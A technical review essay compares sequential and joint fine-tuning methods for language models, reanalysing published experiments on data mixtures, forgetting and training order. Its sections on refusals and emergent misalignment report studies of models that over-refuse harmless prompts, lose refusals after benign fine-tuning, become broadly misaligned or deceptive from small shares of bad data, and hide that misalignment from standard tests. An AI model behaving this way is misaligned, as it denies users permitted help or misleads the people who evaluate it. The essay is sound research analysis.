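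A fault is more plausible because Wang and colleagues tried many settings for UFT and several for SFT, but report no search for the three sequential preference stages. They also chose the SFT model that did best before preference training, but in the experiments by Wang and colleagues at Fudan, the SFT model with the best score wasn't always the best one to continue from.

The Fudan results also show that preference training after SFT needn't ruin Mistral 7B, even though its scores collapsed in the Salesforce runs. With the usual SFT learning rate, DPO nearly tripled the model's AlpacaEval score and raised its MT-Bench score from 5.4 to 6.3, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. SimPO did better than DPO on both. The Fudan runs used different preference data and about ten times as many demonstrations as the Salesforce runs, so they can't replace the missing baselines.

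SFT alone is therefore a better baseline for UFT on Mistral than the sequential models are. UFT trained on the mixture beats SFT by 2.9 points on the newer leaderboard, 1.2 on the older one, 0.45 on MT-Bench and 0.2 on AlpacaEval. The improvement is real, but UFT also had 20,000 additional rated responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of joint training from that of more data.

Some of the gain may not come from the ratings. UFT on UltraChat alone scored 28.89 on IFEval, and adding HelpSteer2 raised the score to 46.03. By the earlier estimate, UFT raises the likelihood of most HelpSteer2 responses, much as SFT would. Plain SFT on all 40,000 responses would show how much of the gain comes from imitating HelpSteer2's answers. Another control would train on both datasets in one stage but keep the SFT loss for the demonstrations. If it matched UFT, then giving demonstrations a score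 of 1 would add only convenience.

### Pooling the evidence or multiplying it

Others had already proposed single-stage methods. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces AIHF, which trains a separate reward model on both demonstrations and preference pairs. The reward is trained to explain the preference pairs and to make the demonstrations likely under its best policy. Training alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward. For demonstrations, the reward update works as in RFT, with the policy's own samples as rejected responses.

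Li and colleagues explain the advantage with an example in which two possible answers are equally good, so the correct probability for each is 0.5, but the data are noisy. In the first case, 100 demonstrations split evenly and ten comparisons favour answer 1 by six to four. In the second, the demonstrations split six to four and 100 comparisons split evenly. A third case, added here, has 100 of each, both split 60 to 40. The table shows the probability that each method gives answer 1 when β is 1.

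| Case | Demonstrations only | Pairs only | In turn | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many demonstrations, few pairs | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Few demonstrations, many pairs | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Many of both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Joint training pools the counts from the two datasets, so a small, noisy dataset has little influence. Training on one dataset and then the other multiplies their odds, so ten comparisons have as much influence as a thousand would. When both datasets favor the same response, two-stage training produces a stronger preference for it than either dataset shows.

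Pooling gives the better estimate if demonstrations and comparisons sample the same preference, which requires people to write answers with the same probabilities that they would use to choose between them. In most instruction-tuning data, how often an answer appears depends more on who was asked to write it than on which answer people prefer. Also, if 60% of demonstrators write the better answer, a developer would usually want a model that writes it more than 60% of the time, and multiplying the odds does that.

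In robot simulations, Li and colleagues gave both AIHF and ordinary RLHF 10,000 demonstrations from a good controller and 20,000 comparisons between mediocre controllers. AIHF did much better on all three tasks, but the setup favours it because only AIHF's reward model was trained on expert behaviour. They also report gains for small Pythia language models, but they used the same public reward model to choose the demonstrations and grade the results. The Minnesota experiments on RFT have the same weakness.

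Cai and colleagues report that ULMA, their earlier single-stage method, beat RLHF and DPO on three existing benchmarks and a new dataset. They also report that improving the quality of the good examples helped ULMA much more than it helped the baselines. This would be expected if joint training keeps a model close to its demonstrations, which helps only when the demonstrations are good.

Hong, Lee and Thorne's ORPO, also from 2024, needs only preference pairs and no reference model. It trains with the SFT loss on the chosen response, plus a term that raises the odds of that response relative to the rejected one. The Fudan paper lists published AlpacaEval scores for ORPO of 14.7 with Llama 3 8B and 12.2 with Mistral, compared with 13.1 and 14.2 for KTO. These scores are weak evidence about merging the stages, because ORPO can also start from a model that has already been through SFT and the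 list doesn't give the starting point.

PAFT, whose authors include Wang and Bi of the UFT paper, runs the two stages in parallel. One copy of the pretrained model learns from demonstrations and another from preferences, each through its own small set of added weights, and the two sets are then merged. Neither stage can overwrite the other during training, but the two sets can still interfere with each other when merged. In the UFT paper, Wang and colleagues call this approach inefficient because it trains two sets of weights.

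### Joint runs that failed

Wang and colleagues at Fudan expected joint training to work, since their theory has SFT and DPO learning the same kind of implicit reward. They trained on UltraFeedback with the sum

SFT loss + λ · (DPO loss),

and adjusted λ during training to keep the model's accuracy on the preference pairs near a target. They tried several ways of adjusting it, and every run gave poor results on downstream tasks.

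The adjustment rule may be part of the problem. As printed, it halves λ whenever accuracy minus the target is below a small threshold, and doubles λ otherwise. This is backwards, because it weakens DPO when accuracy is too low and strengthens it when accuracy is already high. The rule makes sense if the difference means absolute distance from the target. Even then, repeated doubling and halving can make the balance between the losses vary much more than it does with the fixed λ that Fernando and colleagues used.

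Wang and colleagues suspect instead that SFT raises the probability of bad answers along with good ones, and so weakens DPO's tendency to concentrate probability on a few strong answers. As a further test, they split both datasets into four parts and alternated between SFT and DPO. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores after each stage.

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
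| 1 | 4.86 | 8.11 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 11.94 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 13.30 |
| 4 | 5.13 | 5.02 |

Each return to SFT erased DPO's improvement, bringing the score back to about 5. Wang and colleagues read this as an inherent conflict between the objectives in their setting. The forgetting wasn't complete, since DPO reached a higher score in each of the first three rounds. DPO's failure in the fourth round is unexplained.

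The floor of about 5 is close to what SFT on UltraChat normally gives these models, so the SFT stages seem to have pulled the model back to the level of its demonstrations, which by then were worse than what it could write. This is forgetting, as in Fernando and colleagues' theorem, but here it helps the usual order, because a final DPO stage can move the model away from the demonstrations. A joint run on the same data would keep pulling the model back towards them.

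The quality of the demonstrations relative to the preference data may also explain why the two groups got opposite results. Fernando and colleagues took demonstrations from GPT-4 and preference pairs from an older dataset of dialogues with weaker models, so retaining what the model learned from the demonstrations probably helped. In the Fudan data, UltraChat's demonstrations came from ChatGPT, while UltraFeedback's preference data includes responses from GPT-4. Switching frequency also differed, since ALRIGHT can change loss at every step, while the Fudan runs finished a quarter of the data before switching. Running ALRIGHT on the Fudan data would separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training may do better when demonstrations are closer to optimal.

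### Mixing two sets of demonstrations

A more recent comparison involves no preference data, so it isolates the effect of order. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used two sets of mathematics demonstrations: 421,000 short solutions from an online forum, and 152,000 long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and filtered for correct answers. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the long traces alone, on the short solutions followed by the long traces, or on both sets mixed. Each model then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

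The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six sets of competition problems, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Demonstrations | Competition maths, before RL | After RL | GPQA-Diamond, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | 48.91 | 58.95 | 46.21 | 56.94 |
| Short, then long | 48.55 | 51.65 | 46.21 | 54.55 |
| Mixed | 24.63 | 67.36 | 36.24 | 60.98 |

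The mixed model was by far the worst before reinforcement learning, but afterward it led the sequential model by almost 16 points in mathematics, so comparing them right after SFT would have led to the wrong choice of method.

Tang and colleagues attribute the mixed model's low starting accuracy to format. The model had learned two ways of answering, so it sometimes skipped its reasoning or presented the answer inconsistently. Reinforcement learning quickly fixed the format, and accuracy rose at the same time.

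They attribute the sequential model's weaker finish to forgetting, arguing that the long traces overwrote what the short solutions had taught. As evidence, they tested both models, after reinforcement learning, on 100 problems from the short-solution set. The mixed model got 68.63% right and the sequential model 59.19%. But the mixed model's lead is even larger on competition problems that neither model had trained on, so it may lead on the 100 familiar problems because it is better at mathematics, not because it remembers them better.

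Forgetting also can't explain why the sequential model scored 7 points below the model that never saw the short solutions. If the second stage had completely erased the first, the two should have scored the same. Either training on the short solutions first did some lasting harm, or results vary considerably between runs of reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The safer estimate of what the short solutions contributed is the advantage of mixing over the long traces alone, about 8 points.

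The experiment used a single mixture, in which short solutions made up 73% of the examples but only 21% of the tokens. The SFT loss in the paper averages over the tokens of each response, so a short solution counts as much as a reasoning trace many times its length. Almost three-quarters of the training signal therefore came from answers with no explicit reasoning, which helps explain why the mixed model so often left its reasoning out.

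## Experiments that vary the proportion and content of the examples

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce also varied the mixture, training Mistral 7B with UFT on each combination of UltraChat and HelpSteer2 listed earlier. The last three rows of the table give reference points for the rated responses alone, 20,000 demonstrations alone, and no training. The UFT paper has no run on the rated responses alone (its appendices vary only the learning rate and β on demonstrations), but the same group reports one in the UNA paper.

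| Training data | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 demonstrations + 20,000 rated | 44.21 | 56.69 | 6.25 | 7.90 |
| 20,000 + 20,000 | 46.03 | 54.05 | 6.78 | 8.28 |
| 32,000 + 20,000 | 46.76 | 54.38 | 6.54 | 8.23 |
| 65,000 + 20,000 | 41.91 | 52.35 | 6.30 | 9.92 |
| 130,000 + 20,000 | 44.20 | 50.17 | 6.83 | 7.43 |
| 260,000 + 20,000 | 45.80 | 50.17 | 6.45 | 6.85 |
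| Rated responses only | 37.25 | 55.09 | – | 8.78 |
| 20,000 demonstrations only | 28.89 | 51.18 | 6.55 | 7.27 |
| None | 23.22 | 42.58 | 3.15 | 0.31 |

Only TruthfulQA has a clear trend. Its score falls from 56.69 to 50.17 as demonstrations are added, ending close to the score from training on demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger share of preference data helps with bias and ethics, but TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the result is about accuracy. IFEval scores move up and down by as much as 5 points without a trend. The benchmark has only about 540 prompts, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval don't show a trend either.

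### Which data improved instruction following

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on IFEval, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval to the demonstrations and the gain on TruthfulQA to the rated preference data. The reference runs don't support this division. Demonstrations alone raised IFEval by 5.7 points and TruthfulQA by 8.6, while the rated data alone raised them by 14.0 and 12.5. Both kinds of data therefore helped with both skills, and the rated data helped more. On AlpacaEval, the rated data alone did better than five of the six mixtures.

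The run on rated responses used a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 16 and a β of 0.03 instead of 0.01. These differences are unlikely to explain an 8-point gap on IFEval. When Wang and colleagues made the same change in β on demonstrations, the IFEval score changed by only 0.8 points.

The two separate IFEval gains add up to 19.7 points, so a mixture would score 42.9 if the gains were simply additive. The actual mixtures scored between 41.9 and 46.8. Demonstrations therefore probably improved the score, with a gain that roughly added to the gain from the rated responses, but 16,000 demonstrations helped about as much as 260,000.

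It's less clear whether the ratings themselves caused the larger gain, because by the earlier estimate UFT raises the probability of most HelpSteer2 responses, whatever their exact score. In the UNA paper, Wang and colleagues also trained on HelpSteer2 with each chosen response scored 1 and each rejected response scored 0. The IFEval score was 26.49, versus 37.25 with graded scores. The graded version may have done better because the grades are informative, because it also trains the model to imitate most of the rejected responses, or because its learning rate was six times higher.

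Adding judged data instead of demonstrations gave mixed results. When Wang and colleagues added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, to the HelpSteer2 ratings, Mistral scored 51.28 on IFEval and 64.62 on TruthfulQA, higher than any UFT mixture. The same addition lowered Llama 8B's IFEval score from 35.13 to 27.61.

In the sweep, diluting the rated responses with 260,000 demonstrations reduced the gain on TruthfulQA but not on IFEval, which is puzzling if the rated responses produced most of the IFEval gain. One explanation is that training on UltraChat answers doesn't counteract what the model learns from HelpSteer2 about following instructions but does counteract what it learns about falsehoods. Another is that the model learns much more about following instructions from 260,000 demonstrations than from 20,000, which would make up for the dilution. A run on 260,000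 demonstrations alone would distinguish between these explanations, but the UFT paper has demonstrations-only runs at just one size.

### Proportion, volume and weight

The sweep changes the size of the training set as well as the ratio. The smallest set has 36,000 rows and the largest 280,000, so with the same number of passes, the model trained on the largest set gets nearly eight times as many updates as the one trained on the smallest. The fall in TruthfulQA scores could come from the smaller share of rated data, the longer training or both.

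One remedy is to fix the total number of examples. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) describes experiments that divide a set number of examples between SFT and preference training, with SFT getting all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of them. In several cases, the best division beat a worse division of a dataset two to five times larger. These experiments run the two stages in turn with separate losses, so their best division may not be the best for UFT. But the same design would be easy to apply to UFT by using 40,000 rows in every run and changing only the proportions.

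Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Data Schedule* that, even when the total amount of data is fixed, giving one kind a larger share means both that the model sees more of it and that errors on it count for more in each update. They separated these two effects in pretraining, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a mixture with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, with the data unchanged, raised the GSM8K score from 27.67 to 38.59 and the MMLU score from 31.40 to 32.27. They also prove, for a simple regression model with two unrelated kinds of data, that changing the mixture can never beat the best separate learning rates on both kinds at once.

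In UFT, each demonstration's score already acts somewhat like a weight. At the start of training, 260,000 demonstrations would have about the same total influence as the 20,000 rated responses if each demonstration had a score of 0.52 instead of 1. But at β = 0.01, a demonstration with that score would reach its target after its log-probability rose by only about 8 nats, and training would then keep it there. Keeping the score at 1 and multiplying the loss on each demonstration by 1/24 would give the same initial balance without stopping the rise so early. Varying this multiplier would show whether UFT needs fewer demonstrations or just less influence from them.

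### Small doses of refusals

The content of the demonstrations may matter more than their number. Almost all the evidence on this comes from plain SFT, where no example carries a score. Some of it should carry over to UFT, because UFT's update on a demonstration is SFT's update with a positive weight, so a habit that a model picks up from demonstrations under SFT should grow under UFT too. How much it grows is harder to predict, since UFT's weight fades and rated responses in the same mixture can counteract the habit. Those responses can only counteract faults that raters scored, and HelpSteer2 has no separate rating for safety. The UFT paper doesn't test refusals either, so a change in them would have gone unnoticed.

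In an early experiment, reported in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset written by an OpenAI model, and added between 100 and 2,000 safe responses to harmful requests, most of them refusals. These additions enlarged the training set by at most a tenth, so the extra volume can't explain much of any change in the model's behavior.

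Without safety examples in the training set, 44 of the model's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2% to 5% of the training set) made the responses substantially less harmful. With 2,000 (about 9%), the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as where to shoot a photo. Its AlpacaEval score hardly changed, from 30.2 without safety examples to 33.0 with 2,000, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

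Each refusal was a reasonable answer to its own prompt, but the examples don't specify where refusing should stop, so the model has to infer this from which prompts got refusals. It also refused harmless prompts with alarming words, and Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few such prompts. They also found that refusals didn't extend far enough to requests phrased differently. Training on refusals of harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide") than training on refusals of instructions did.

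Later studies mostly add the missing harmless examples. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models trained on safety examples alone complied with 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful requests but refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding ordinary examples cut these refusals sharply but raised compliance with harmful requests to between 4.0% and 7.3%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested a grid of 15 combinations and found the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

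The number of refusals in a mixture is a poor predictor of over-refusal unless the rest of the mixture is also known. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers added many refusals while keeping the number of general examples fixed. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the general share fixed most of the over-refusal. The remaining mistakes were refusals to people asking how to help a friend in crisis, and these stopped only after the developers added more examples of such requests. The tests during this tuning had only 34 harmless prompts, so the doubling is a rough figure, but the smaller general share is a plausible cause.

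*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports the reverse case, using the same 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved the model's abilities better but reduced the gain in safety. This resembles the fall in TruthfulQA scores when UltraChat dilutes HelpSteer2.

Safety data can make a model more or less safe depending on its source. In *DataRx* (2026), models trained on GSM8K became less safe as the share of safe examples from the BeaverTails dataset rose. A few safe examples from Aegis made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes undid part of the improvement. UFT would give all of these examples the same score of 1.

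### Harmless demonstrations that weaken refusals

A dataset with no harmful content and no refusals can also teach a model to comply with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning seven chat models, which had already learned to refuse, on several ordinary datasets. The table shows results for three instruction datasets, with 21 LoRA runs on each.

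| Dataset | Runs that weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Most single-task datasets changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K, which raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 points apart.

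A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the fine-tuned models' internal activity. The models still encoded this distinction but no longer used it to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to damage in the mechanism that turns such information into a refusal. It lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the shape of the loss around the safe model. It also notes that compliance sometimes reaches its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

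These studies all start from a model already trained to refuse. UFT starts from a pretrained model without that training, which has less refusal behavior to lose, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It does apply to anyone who later fine-tunes a finished chat model on demonstrations. Giving each demonstration a score of 1 wouldn't help. A polite, helpful Alpaca answer may well deserve that score, but the model would still see only examples of complying.

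### Emergent misalignment

A model can learn more from fine-tuning than its examples contain. Betley and colleagues (2025), for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. A model can therefore learn different things from much the same response depending on the request, a difference that a score based only on code quality wouldn't measure.

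Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on the wrong advice became broadly misaligned, but models trained on correct advice didn't. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot by eye, did slightly more harm than obvious ones. They then mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000, so differences between their mixtures, unlike those in the UFT sweep, can't be due to the amount of data.

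Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, diluted bad demonstrations with harmless ones and tested the models on standard questions and on versions that shared some feature with the bad examples, such as an answer format that looks like code. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical advice to Alpaca and measured whether the model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. The table shows how much bad data each study used.

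| Bad demonstrations | Mixed with | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | GPT-4o | Mild misalignment at 25% bad |
| Insecure code | Secure code | GPT-4o | Mild misalignment at 75% bad |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | GPT-4o | Standard questions: under 0.4% misaligned, even at 90% bad. Code-like format: 22.3% at 20% bad |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Standard questions: under 2.1%, even at 90% bad. Code-like format: 31.2% at 20% bad |
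| Poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | Standard questions: 0%. Three questions about the sea or seafood: 1.4% to 8.7% at 20% bad |
| Wrong medical advice | Alpaca | Qwen2.5 7B | Honesty score down 25% at 1% bad |
| Wrong medical advice | Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty score down 8% at 1% bad |

The thresholds can't be compared directly because the tests and models differ, but the results for insecure code help explain each other. A small amount of ordinary chat keeps answers to ordinary questions free of misalignment, presumably because it covers that kind of prompt, but it does much less for prompts that resemble the coding examples. The model has learned to behave differently in these two contexts, and a standard test covers only one of them. Even with 5% insecure code in the mixture, Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment when they asked for the answer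 as a Python string.

Averaged across all the questions, misalignment in the code-like format rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at a middle share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this difference and found it again. A sweep that reports only averages, as UFT's does, could hide similar reversals.

The 1% result needs more caution because it comes from one honesty measure, and the effect is much larger in one model than in the other. On a second test, DeceptionBench, Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad advice, 21.1% at a 5% share, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. These changes look like noise, though Hu and colleagues take the figure at 30% as the start of clear misalignment. Qwen's rate rose steadily, from 18.9% with no bad advice to 26.3% at a 20% share. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*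 (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty when 1% to 5% of samples are bad, and finds that reducing a much larger share only partly improves honesty.

More training on good examples hides misalignment without fully removing it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead cut the score to 0.5%. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples, the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from coding. Neither mixing the data nor putting the good examples last reliably removes the misalignment. This matters when choosing between joint and sequential training, because a model trained either way could pass a test on standard questions.

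Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and in OpenAI's models they found one associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. This feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Its activity was therefore an early sign of a problem that ordinary tests missed.

How harmful an example looks is a poor guide to how much misalignment it causes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares several datasets on Qwen2.5 32B. Bad medical advice caused the most misalignment, well above reckless advice on extreme sports, whose harm is more explicit. Insecure code caused almost none, with one misaligned answer in 1,600. The experiment used a single random seed, but the low figure for insecure code is consistent with Betley and colleagues'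 result varying a good deal between models.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping training early can teach the task without causing the misalignment. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. UFT's fading weight might have a similar effect on long demonstrations, but it would do little for short ones.

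One of OpenAI's experiments comes closer to training with a loss that uses scores. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers it produced itself, rather than showing it wrong answers. This also caused broad misalignment, so a numerical reward was enough without demonstrations. A demonstration of bad advice with a score of 1 combines both signals, text to imitate and a high score. A low score should have the opposite effect. An easy, direct test would train one model on a UFT mixture where the bad advice has a score of 1 and another on the same mixture with the raters' own scores for that advice, then compare them on prompts with and without cues from the bad examples.

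### Correct answers in conflicting styles

Demonstrations can interfere with each other even when none is bad. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, took 1,000 reasoning problems with solutions and had DeepSeek-R1 write a reversed version of each. If the original asks for a gas molecule's energy given its temperature, the reversed version asks for the temperature given the energy. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the original problems, the reversed ones or both. The table gives average percentage accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

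| Demonstrations | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 25.9 | 42.6 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 reversed | 27.5 | 46.6 | 57.4 |
| 500 of each | 24.5 | 40.3 | – |
| 1,000 of each | 23.1 | 31.5 | 53.6 |

With the total fixed at 1,000, mixing lowered the 7B model's average score by only 2.3 points compared with the original problems alone. Doubling the data lowered it by another 8.8 points, although every added example was of a kind that worked well by itself. The average includes a small competition set on which one problem is worth about 3 points, but the 7B model also fell from 77.0% to 56.0% on 500 other mathematics problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14B model did better with the mixture than with the original problems, so the interference may depend on model size.

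Deng and colleagues then ran DPO, using each problem's own solution as the chosen response and the solution to its reversed counterpart as the rejected one. The rejected response was usually sound reasoning for a different question. DPO raised the mixed 7B model from 31.5 to 38.6, which made up only part of the loss from mixing. The model still scored below both models trained on one direction, even after DPO lowered their scores by 2.3 and 2.8 points.

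The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to mixed training leaving the model unable to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart. After this training, the right solution was more likely than the wrong-direction one by only 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token, but over a 1,000-token solution that adds up to 50 to 100 nats, an overwhelming preference for the right one. The model could apparently still match a complete solution to its question, so the loss of accuracy probably has another cause, such as mistakes in the middle of a solution.

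Mixing worked better for Tang and colleagues, whose mixed model started poorly but recovered during reinforcement learning. The later training stage may explain why their result differed from Deng and colleagues'. Rewarding correct final answers could strengthen whichever style produced them, while Deng and colleagues' DPO rewarded the matching direction without checking correctness.

UFT's mixture also combines two styles, but its sweep shows no sign of the same breakdown. On IFEval, every mixture did better than either dataset alone.

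## Observation of released models and published training recipes

Developers train released models on far more data than most controlled experiments use. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce ran most of their comparisons on 20,000 demonstrations and 20,000 rated responses, whereas the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on 2.27 million demonstrations and 200,000 preference pairs. Released models are therefore useful for observing what SFT and preference training do with realistic data, but much less useful for explaining those effects, because each training stage differs from the others in its data, its loss and its place in the training order.

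Most developers also publish only the finished model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 as open families with a checkpoint for each stage. Even these checkpoints don't give general answers, because a stage's effect can differ between models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT narrowed the range of likely continuations by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT.

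### Answers lost and gained

A model's average score can stay the same while some of its answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared almost 30 models with their starting checkpoints question by question, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted both kinds of change and subtracted an estimate of the changes due to lucky guesses. The table gives some of the totals, as percentages of all questions.

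| Model | Training since the starting checkpoint | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning of a base model | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | The same | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The same | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | Reasoning training of a base model | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| LIMO 32B | A little reasoning data, on a chat model | 2.6 | 6.2 |
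| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | A lot of reasoning data about code, on a chat model | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The smaller Qwen model's net gain of 2.8 points includes a loss of 8.2 points. It gained 19.0 points and lost 4.2 in mathematics, but gained 5.2 and lost 16.5 in the "culture" category. That category contains only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used training pipelines cause less forgetting than research on continual learning had suggested.

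Their correction for guessing seems too small, though. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives it a score of 70%. If training doesn't change what it knows and it guesses again at random, 7.5% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 7.5% go from wrong to right. The formula subtracts only 3 points from each, because it assumes that the model gets a previously guessed question wrong 30% of the time, its overall error rate, when the true rate is 75%. The remaining 4.5 points of losses are counted as forgetting, and the remaining 4.5 points of gains as learning. Real models probably guess more consistently, since INTELLECT-2, which by Harmon and colleagues' account hardly changed, shows little more than 1 point in each direction. The correction doesn't affect the difference between gains and losses, because it subtracts the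 same amount from both.

The models may also still be able to give some of the answers that seemed lost. Nemotron's code models often put the answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss it. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples and chat models direct instructions, so part of the change after instruction tuning comes from the difference in prompts.

The main limitation for choosing between separate and joint training is that an "Instruct" model has usually been trained on both demonstrations and preferences, so the totals don't show which of them caused Llama's 10.8-point drop. Harmon and colleagues mention UFT as a possible remedy for forgetting but didn't test a model trained with it.

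Merging averages a model's weights from before and after a training stage in the hope of keeping the strengths of both versions. It didn't reliably help in tests. OpenThinker 7B improved slightly when merged with its starting model, but Qwen2.5 Coder got worse, and a merged OpenThinker3 repeated words and often never reached an answer.

The Olmo 3 developers had better results from merging two 32-billion-parameter models trained through the same stage with different random seeds. In mathematics, the merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher than the two originals. One likely reason is that the weights of two such models are more similar than those of a model and its later version. PAFT merges a copy trained on demonstrations with one trained on preferences, which falls between these cases, so neither result shows whether it works.

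### What SFT and DPO each change

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting more broadly, as any drift that harms a model's abilities, habits or reliability. They further trained seven released chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on general data mixed with either legal or medical data. Each model went through SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The main comparison of these methods is only partly controlled, because the SFT runs used 60,000 demonstrations and a learning rate five times higher than the DPO runs, which used 126,000 preference pairs.

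SFT did much more damage than DPO alone. On the legal data, SFT shortened answers by 39.3% in Gemma and 35.8% in Llama, but barely shortened Qwen's. It also lowered Llama's scores in languages other than English by as much as 29.4%. DPO on its own usually lowered performance by a few per cent, although Llama became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests and multilingual scores fell by around 9%.

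Some of this does not hurt the user. A lawyer, for example, may well prefer shorter answers. Gemma's largest drop, 54.9%, came on prompts from which Thede and colleagues had deleted the question. The model increasingly declined to answer these prompts, which seems fairly reasonable.

A separate experiment by Thede and colleagues compares the two losses better, because it matched the number of examples, the share of legal data, the learning rate and the batch size. The average fall was 2.71% for DPO and 12.66% for SFT, so the difference in learning rates doesn't explain the gap. The text of the responses could still explain some of it, because the SFT demonstrations and the DPO pairs came from different datasets. If the demonstrations were shorter or weaker than what these chat models already wrote, SFT would have trained the models to imitate them. Running SFT on the chosen responses from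 the DPO pairs, as Geng and colleagues did in their own experiments, would test this.

In the main runs, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. These results don't support the explanation that DPO forgets less because it learns less.

DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. Llama's fall in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of the points in a reference answer went from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. This is the opposite of the erosion that UFT is meant to prevent. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score could reflect padding rather than a return of the old behaviour. They also started from finished chat models, so their SFT stage, unlike UFT, could damage good behaviour the models had already learned.

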